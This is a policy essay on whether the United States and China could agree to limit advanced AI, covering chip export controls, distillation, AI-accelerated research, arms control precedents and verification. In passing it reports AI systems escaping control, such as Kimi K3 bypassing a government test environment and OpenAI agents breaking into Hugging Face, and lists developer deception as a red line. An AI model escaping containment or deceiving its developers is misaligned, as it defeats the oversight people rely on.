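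These pauses show that companies in a race can stop, at least briefly, without a treaty or a court order. The law contributed little to the pauses. China's registration rule wouldn't have covered an unreleased research model. California requires developers to report a loss of control only when it causes injury or death, although they must also report some cases in which a model deceives them.

Comparing the United States and China by their known accidents would be unfair to the United States, which has had more of them. American companies have the most capable models, and they can expect leaks if they hide an incident. If no escape from a Chinese laboratory is reported, there may have been none, or the company may have kept quiet. Chinese models can get around restrictions. In August, Kimi K3 bypassed the barriers of a British government test environment, The Straits Times reports.

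### What Chinese scientists and officials say about loss of control

In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control specifically in connection with AI, which he is not known to have done before. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati warns against reading too much into this, because "control" in Chinese policy can mean human control of a machine, the Party's political control, or a preference for Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but real shift. Officials considered the risks of advanced models distant when Chinese models lagged, and they have become more interested in those risks as Chinese models approach the frontier.

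Not all official experts think the danger is urgent. The state-affiliated think tank whose coding tests Concordia AI described acknowledged that AGI could escape control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Anthropic and OpenAI staff who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years would disagree with that timing, though both views can be sincere.

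Some of China's most prominent scientists are more worried. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance, have both warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) notes that Xi sent Yao a letter of praise in 2024, which suggests that such warnings are politically acceptable. Brakel also names opponents of restraint, including Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, and the science minister, Yin Hejun.

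Yao and Xue have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yao and Bengio agreed on red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers about its ability to do these things. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called on developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and on governments to agree on red lines that others can verify.

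People who attend such meetings are probably more worried than their colleagues, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think. But people from both systems can describe the danger in the same terms. Some of these ideas have also reached companies. DeepSeek's December policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

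## Whether a lead can be kept and used to bargain

The case for a wide American lead combines three claims: that the United States can pull further ahead, that China is racing it to build the most capable AI, and that a China far behind would be more willing to accept limits. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, chip controls might widen the lead but make China less willing to talk.

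### How compute limits a follower

AI developers need compute to train new models, test research ideas and run finished models for customers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier. A developer short of chips has to choose between training, research and serving customers. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a great deal of its compute into the next generation of models. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

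Better methods can make up for some missing chips, but researchers need chips to find those methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(work × compute).

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. If both countries had equal numbers of researchers, China would then make discoveries at about 30% (1/√11) of the American pace.

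China can't easily close this gap with its own chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. By this estimate, which Anthropic cites, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of those Nvidia makes, and the share will fall to 2% in 2027. It would halve even if Huawei's output held steady, as long as Nvidia's doubled. The comparison omits other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Chinese factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

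### Export controls and the ways around them

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made a version with slower connections, the H800, and sold it in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the United States banned sales of the H800 to China too, and Nvidia replaced it with the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the United States added controls on fast memory.

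The Trump administration has gone back and forth on chip sales to China. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. It also dropped a Biden rule that would have limited how many chips most countries could buy, which was meant partly to keep chips from reaching China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

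Chinese developers also get American compute without Washington's approval. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Renting chips abroad, unlike smuggling them, was legal when Anthropic wrote about it in May 2026.

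Distillation gives a follower some of the benefit of chips it doesn't have. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that makes 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on. Distillation therefore can't replace pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It is more useful later, when a developer needs good examples of reasoning, coding and tool use. It also does more to help a follower approach the leader's public models than to help it overtake them. The White House has published a memo on the practice, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

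Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls. That is true, but Chinese companies have had a much stronger reason to buy from Huawei since they lost reliable access to Nvidia's chips.

### A smaller percentage and the same delay

The controls have deprived China of a lot of compute, but they haven't clearly left its models further behind. The gap has shrunk in percentage terms. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research company, that the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year and was 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's figure for October was about 3%.

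The lead has not shrunk when measured in time. Ahmed's figure for November, up to nine months, is no lower than Epoch AI's average since 2023. The gap in test scores can narrow even when the gap in time does not, because most tests have a maximum score. When the leader is already near that maximum, a follower's score gets closer to the leader's even if the follower takes just as long to reach each level.

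If Cotra's formula is roughly right, a follower working at a third of the leader's pace should fall further behind every year, so a steady lag is surprising. Either compute for experiments matters less than the formula implies, or Chinese developers have had more compute than the controls were meant to allow, or they make up much of the difference by learning from the leader.

### Whether AI-assisted research makes leads grow

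The best evidence that AI could extend a lead is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

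Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research effort. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress, and compute kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast. By Cotra's formula, that would take nine times as much work unless researchers also get more compute for experiments. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. A follower could match this only with AI assistants nearly as good and enough chips to run them.

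OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

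AI's help is only one possible reason. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company had catching up to do. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw thinks OpenAI may have fixed its problems with pretraining and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The test text is also a small sample of the company's own code.

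As Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write software. Broader measures of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The twofold speed-up at Anthropic is therefore better evidence about AI-assisted research than the sevenfold one at OpenAI.

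Even a real doubling of the leader's pace widens the gap only if followers can't copy what caused it. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the doubling happens. The table shows how far behind it would be two years later.

| Follower's pace | Lag in time | Gap in capability, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.5 months | 31 |
| One and a half times the old pace | 9.5 months | 19 |
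| Doubles too, seven months after the leader's | 7 months | 14 |

Only the follower that doesn't speed up at all ends up 12 to 24 months behind, which is how far behind Anthropic wants China to be. But the gap in capability at least doubles in every case, so a seven-month lag could come to matter much more than it does now.

China kept up after the last big acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% speed-up to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, began to spread. OpenAI previewed its first such model, o1, that September. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable one, R1, with a paper on its methods. Ideas also spread between developers through open weights, departing employees and the public models' own answers. Gul describes dozens of strong Chinese developers, and only one of them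 has to work out a method and publish it for the others to learn it.

AI-assisted research may spread more slowly, because a company can keep its best model private, where outsiders cannot distil it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are counted. Comparisons of public models could therefore understate the American lead. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

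Secrecy protects a lead but makes it harder for developers to agree on common limits. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss record lets competitors see more clearly where the company stands. He published it anyway because he thinks developers urgently need shared safety measures.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. They don't find the secrecy or the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from policies meant to win such a race.

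Chinese policy mostly supports this view. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. Officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs authorities had told agents not to let the H200 in, though Beijing soon approved some purchases. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably have taken every chip it could get, but Beijing seems to have cared at least as much about building up its own chipmakers.

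But a country short of chips might concentrate on adoption because that is the contest it can win. If so, its present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with more compute. China's 2017 AI plan already aimed for world leadership by 2030. There has also been some secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

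Several developments in 2026 look more like a race. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on some tests, and DeepSeek now has a release policy for models that match or beat the frontier. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

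These are signs that China wants very capable AI, which few people doubt. They aren't evidence of a state programme to reach superintelligence first, although such a programme might be secret. The difference matters for an agreement because, if Beijing mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, a limit on superintelligence would interfere little with that goal, while limits on chips would interfere with it a great deal. Rendall and colleagues point out that American policy isn't consistent with an all-out race either, since Washington keeps loosening its own chip controls.

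### What a leader can offer and what a follower fears

A leader has things to trade, such as access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes an international agency to certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and an agreement under which only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Suppliers could enforce this because there are few of them. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

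The offer is worth less if a country can get chips without joining, whether by smuggling servers, renting data centres or buying chips sold without conditions. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, it asked for a share of the revenue but not for limits on AI.

A state that has fallen far behind may also fear an agreement, because stopping development would make its inferiority permanent and leave it unable to punish a leader that later broke its promises. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think Aschenbrenner too readily assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it with acceptable losses.

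A simple example can combine both arguments. Suppose Beijing values catching up at 100, and trying and failing at 20. If its chance of catching up is *q*, continuing to compete is worth

20 + 80*q*.

With a 40% chance, competing is worth 52 to Beijing, and with a 10% chance it is worth 28. A wider American lead therefore makes competing less attractive, but it also makes an agreement less attractive. Stopping might be worth 60 to Beijing near parity and only 25 from far behind, so Beijing would sign in the first case and refuse in the second. Washington could change that refusal by promising chips and technology worth another 10 points, but only if Beijing saw more than a 30% chance that Washington would deliver.

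The leader must also want an agreement. A government that expects to win easily has less reason to accept limits on itself, so a close rival may make Washington more willing to bargain. Chow (2026) wrote in July, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that China's advances had brought American AI policy to a crossroads.

### From the Baruch Plan to the arms treaties

The United States tried to bargain from a monopoly in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, including uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

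The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. As Moscow saw it, the plan would have stopped the Soviet project while the Americans kept their weapons and knowledge until they were satisfied with the controls. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted in December, and the plan failed in the Security Council. The Soviets exploded their first bomb in August 1949.

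The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements more easily when they were closer in nuclear strength. In 1972 they froze their numbers of missile launchers and limited missile defences. The Soviet Union had more missiles and the United States had more warheads, so neither was accepting permanent inferiority. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

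This doesn't prove that parity produced the treaties. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos, and Stalin might have rejected inspectors whatever the nuclear balance. The 1987 treaty also followed a show of strength. NATO began deploying new missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks, returned in 1985 and eventually signed. But NATO was responding to missiles the Soviet Union had already deployed, so the case is better evidence for matching a rival than for getting far ahead of one.

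The United States and the Soviet Union also signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States had roughly seven times as many warheads. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep building weapons and testing them underground. A weaker state may therefore accept limits as long as they don't stop it from catching up, but a cap on AI capabilities probably would stop it.

China has repeatedly refused nuclear limits while it was behind. It denounced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as an attempt to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, tested its first bomb the next year, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. More recently, it declined to join American and Russian talks on the size of nuclear arsenals, arguing that the countries with far more warheads should cut first.

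The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan and had its own atomic bomb three years later. If leads in AI compound, though, a state that refuses an agreement might never catch up. That gives it more reason to accept a good offer early, and more reason to use force if it doesn't get one.

### China's conduct after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 was a small test of these arguments, because it showed China an American ability it couldn't match. Anthropic reports that in one month the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025. The company also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to a side still sharpening its swords while its opponent had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

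If weakness makes Beijing more willing to agree, it should have become more cooperative after April. In some ways it did. Xi spoke of loss of control in July, and in September the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. But China also resisted, as one would expect from a state afraid of being locked out. It set up its own international organisation for AI, and its state press rejected the call by Anthropic's leaders for a slowdown. Chinese companies meanwhile kept building stronger models.

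The timing of the dialogue favours neither argument. By the time the two governments agreed to it, many people believed, because of Kimi K3, that China had almost caught up, so Beijing may have felt either weak or strong. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, and both governments could have agreed to talk because they feared AI itself. Beijing hasn't publicly accepted any limit on how capable its models may become, and a follower gives up little by agreeing to talk, however far behind it is.

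## Whether democracies and autocracies keep agreements with each other

An agreement to limit AI would help only if Washington and Beijing each expected the other to keep it. Many Americans doubt that China would, because Chinese citizens can't vote out a leader who breaks a promise. Beijing can answer that an American promise may last only until the next election. Political scientists have tested both claims, mostly with data on trade, alliances and military threats, because rivals have signed too few arms treaties for statistical analysis.

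### Why a democracy's word might count for more

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon published a mathematical model of crises in which two governments publicly raise the stakes until one backs down or they fight. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, and Fearon called this harm an audience cost. The greater the harm, the less sense it makes to bluff, so rivals take the threat more seriously. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face higher audience costs because voters can remove them. The paper had no data and dealt with threats, but others extended its reasoning to promises. If voters punish a leader for breaking a treaty, foreign governments have more reason to trust the leader to keep it.

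Surveys have found evidence of audience costs. Michael Tomz (2007) told some Americans about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about a president who threatened to intervene but didn't. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the second president. But voters who dislike a treaty may well approve of a president leaving it.

Legislatures could also make promises more reliable. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that when a government needs its legislature's consent, both it and its foreign partners learn early whether the country will carry out a deal. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, a 1993 study of Japan and the United States, adds that domestic politics affects how easily other countries can monitor compliance. Outsiders can read congressional hearings, for example, but not the minutes of China's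 Politburo.

Democracies reach more agreements with each other than with autocracies. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* examined trade agreements after the Second World War and found two democracies about twice as likely to sign one as a democracy and an autocracy, and about four times as likely as two autocracies. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used records of how pairs of states treated each other between 1953 and 1978, and found that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more than mixed pairs. The two studies disagree about whether two autocracies cooperate more than a mixed pair, but both found that mixed pairs, such as the United States and China, cooperate less than two democracies. Neither shows that mixed pairs break more of the agreements they reach.

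### Autocrats who answer to somebody

Autocrats can also face domestic audiences that punish them for backing down. Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, partly because of his retreat over Cuba. Jessica Weeks (2008) compared military disputes from the second half of the twentieth century and found that most kinds of autocracy made threats about as credibly as democracies did. The exceptions were mainly personal dictatorships, in which nobody near the top can safely punish the ruler. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) pointed out that many of the disputes in such data involved no real threat. With better data, they found that democracies had no advantage in making credible threats.

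Cooperation also varies among types of autocracy. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) used millions of news reports of dealings between states from 1990 to 2004 and found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personal dictatorships. Chyzh (2014) looked directly at whether states sign agreements and comply with them. "Boss" regimes, in which one person dominates a ruling party, were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other autocracies differed from democracies slightly or not at all.

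So it matters which type of autocracy China is. For decades after Mao's death its leaders shared power and retired on schedule, but Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has filled the Party leadership with allies. If that makes Xi a boss, Chyzh's result suggests that Beijing would sign readily but comply less. The same study found that all regimes comply less when their partner is a boss, so the United States might comply less too. These results are averages over many treaties, most of them far less important than a limit on AI. Also, a single ruler who wanted the agreement could enforce it at home with little resistance.

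Research on military alliances gives a further reason for caution about both countries. In a later study covering 1816 to 1944, Leeds found that autocracies broke alliances more often than democracies, but major powers did so more often than minor ones. In 2009 Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel reported that autocracies were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader with different supporters took power, while such a change made no clear difference in democracies.

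### Who broke what

The arms control record is less kind to democracies than the alliance data.

| Agreement | What it limited | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Washington and Moscow kept it, apart from radioactive leaks from underground tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
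| SALT I freeze, 1972 | Missile launchers | Both sides kept it, and continued to observe it after it expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar, then dismantled it; the United States left in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Missiles and bombers | The United States never ratified it; both sides largely observed it until the United States exceeded a limit in 1986 |
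| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; Washington accused Russia of a breach in 2014 and left in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran's uranium enrichment | Inspectors found Iran within the main limits; the United States left in 2018, and Iran then exceeded them |

The Soviet Union and Russia stayed in treaties and cheated, while the United States left them openly. Their political systems help explain the difference. A programme employing tens of thousands of people, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, would be very hard to hide from a free press for 20 years. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and no journalist or court could show otherwise. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme only in 1992.

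The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention banning them existed. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to America, wrote that colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. An open political system makes cheating harder, but that is of limited use if the other side doesn't believe the evidence of compliance.

The convention had no inspections, according to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). Its signatories didn't think they could check compliance, but they signed anyway because a violation wouldn't have been a critical threat. A violation of a limit on frontier AI might be, so governments couldn't be as relaxed about compliance.

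The Iran deal shows that a democracy's open politics can give its partners warning that it may break an agreement without preventing it from doing so. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel the deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed two-thirds of the votes. Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and withdrew from it after he won. He was keeping a promise to voters who had never liked the deal, so he faced no audience cost for leaving.

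Suppose each American presidential election had a one-in-five chance of electing a president who would abandon an agreement with China. The agreement would survive one election 80% of the time and three elections about half the time. If AI is changing as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI expect, an agreement might provide most of its benefit within a single presidential term. A treaty would be politically harder to abandon than a president's personal promise, but it would need the votes of 67 senators.

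Open withdrawal is usually less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other side can respond. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, so Russia had plenty of time to adjust when President George W. Bush withdrew. In an AI agreement, the same notice period would be nearly as long as the American lead, and a government could use those months to prepare a forbidden training run.

China's record is mixed. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw Chinese break-ins fall steeply, though the fall had begun the year before, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. China did better at enforcing an environmental commitment. After 2012, factories in eastern China illegally made CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that China had promised to phase out. Monitoring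 stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace the emissions. Beijing cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Outsiders could measure the emissions but not the hacking, and the government had little to gain from protecting the factories but more to gain from the hacking.

### New START after February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Good Authority, *As New START expires, what's next?*). The treaty had been due to expire in February 2021, but an American election saved it. Joe Biden extended it two weeks after taking office, with two days to spare.

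Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Even so, the American government had high confidence that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," according to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

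Washington never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister promised restraint "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits". Such an arrangement can work, since both sides kept to the SALT I freeze for years after it expired. But without a treaty, neither side has to share data or allow inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that both could load many spare warheads onto existing missiles, and expects each to plan for the worst.

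The American government wants the next agreement to include China. NTI cites an American estimate that China has a little over 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and is on course for 1,000 by 2030. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. However, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. The omission might mean that China is slightly more open to negotiating, or only that the statement was short.

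Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes an agenda for that dialogue. Each of the three would pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already under that number, so nobody would have to make cuts, and satellites can count missiles and bombers well enough without inspectors. The pledge wouldn't limit warheads, and China's many empty silos would be awkward to count. Lewis wants it mainly to buy time before the three arsenals grow. An AI agreement could also start with a ceiling somewhat above what anyone has built, but at the present pace developers would reach it much sooner than China would reach 700 launchers.

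Disputes over other issues also tend to halt nuclear talks. The United States broke off its talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. China held one round with Washington in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. AI talks would face the same risk, especially over Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips.

### What the agreements that worked had in common

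The most successful nuclear agreements began with a fear that both sides shared. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and parents in many countries were then worried about radioactive fallout in milk. Even without treaties, Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent accidental detonations. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that rivals can cooperate on the same thing they compete over.

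Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents to see which AI risks worried both countries. They found at least moderate overlap on every major kind of risk except privacy. The agreement was strongest on fairly tame matters, such as telling users how a system works. They collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since cancelled one of the most important, Biden's order on AI. OpenAI's escaped agents and Xi's remarks on loss of control are more recent signs of a shared fear, but nothing in AI has yet frightened two governments as much as the Cuban missile crisis did.

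A rough balance between the two sides also mattered, as in the SALT I freeze. The United States and China could strike a similar bargain in principle, since the United States is ahead in chips and China in electricity and rare earths. But a single model release can shift the balance in AI, whereas warhead numbers changed slowly enough for diplomats to negotiate over them for years. An AI deal that seemed fair at first might seem badly one-sided within months.

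Both sides could also check that the other was keeping to the nuclear limits. They counted missile silos by satellite, and the 1972 agreements forbade interfering with the satellites. Under the INF Treaty, Moscow let American inspectors watch missiles being destroyed. AI is much less visible from outside, and some of it loses its value once a rival has seen it. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that counting explosives doesn't reduce their number, but "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". Whether technical checks on chips and data centres could replace satellites is a separate question.

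Finally, powerful groups at home benefited from the agreements. President Kennedy won American generals' support for the test ban by promising a large programme of underground tests, which also gave the weapons laboratories work. The Senate approved the ban by 80 votes to 19. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted relief from military spending.

For AI, the most important such group would be the companies. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies that joined could charge governments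 more, get public help with the costs of compliance, and avoid being shut out of large markets.

A cartel would give companies the kind of stake that the weapons laboratories had in underground testing. It fits some dangers better than others. Knowing which systems are military helps if the worry is drones or automated targeting, but a superintelligence that escaped from a medical research company would be just as dangerous as one from an army, and the company could have complied with every rule of the cartel until then. A cap on the most capable systems would also cost some companies money, especially chip sellers.

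### The objection that there is no precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They went through arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The apparent exceptions are weaker than they look:

- **Biological weapons.** These could harm the side that used them, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts thought they would add a "negligible" amount of deterrence.
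- **Nuclear weapons in space.** The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting them there but not developing them, and the superpowers had largely lost interest in the idea.
- **Missile defences.** The ABM Treaty limited a technology that didn't work well. Once it began to look workable, the United States left.
- **Nuclear warheads.** The START treaties came after each side already had enough to retaliate with, so additional warheads were worth little.

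The INF Treaty also left both sides with substitutes, since they kept missiles on submarines and aircraft that could hit many of the same targets. Smaller states have given up powerful weapons, but they could often rely on a major power for protection, which the United States and China cannot do. Advanced AI may have no substitute, and unlike extra warheads, further gains in capability may stay valuable however much a country already has.

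Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it too early to say whether verified limits would be more practical than the alternatives, which include a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. They think the best-supported precedent is non-proliferation, in which the leading powers keep a technology to themselves and agree on how to use it. That would reduce the number of developers who could cause a disaster, but the two most likely to cause one could continue developing the technology.

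One answer to the objection is that history has offered very few chances. Governments seriously considered giving up nuclear weapons with the Baruch Plan in 1946 and at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, where Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreement but fell out over missile defence. If those were the only two real opportunities, and each had a 50% chance of success, both would still have failed a quarter of the time. Even with a 75% chance each, both would have failed about 6% of the time. The record is a reason for pessimism, but it can't show that success is very unlikely. The lack of a precedent also didn't stop the superpowers from agreeing in 1987 to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles.

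A better answer is that uncontrollable AI may have a substitute in AI that people can control. A country that gives up a nuclear weapon loses something it can use, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control has no military use. A treaty that banned only uncontrollable systems would let both countries keep AI for their armies, factories and hospitals. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves describe a future in which developers learn to make one class of systems safe and then have little incentive to build other systems that are only modestly more capable.

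This works only while both governments believe the forbidden systems are uncontrollable and the gain from building them is modest. If engineers on one side became convinced they had solved the control problem for a far more powerful system, their government would again be giving up a weapon with no substitute, and the other side would have good reason to expect it to leave the agreement.

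## What an AI agreement could verify

Bengio gives two conditions for an AI treaty to succeed. The parties must have a common interest, in this case avoiding human extinction, and each must be able to check that the others comply. The first condition requires governments to understand the danger. The second is unusually hard because AI is mostly software, which a developer can easily change or hide. Most proposals for checking compliance therefore start with the chips, which are physical and expensive and which only a few companies can make.

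### Why inspections can weaken the inspected side

Inspectors allowed to go anywhere at any time could catch nearly all cheating. States rarely allow this because, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the two sides go on arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

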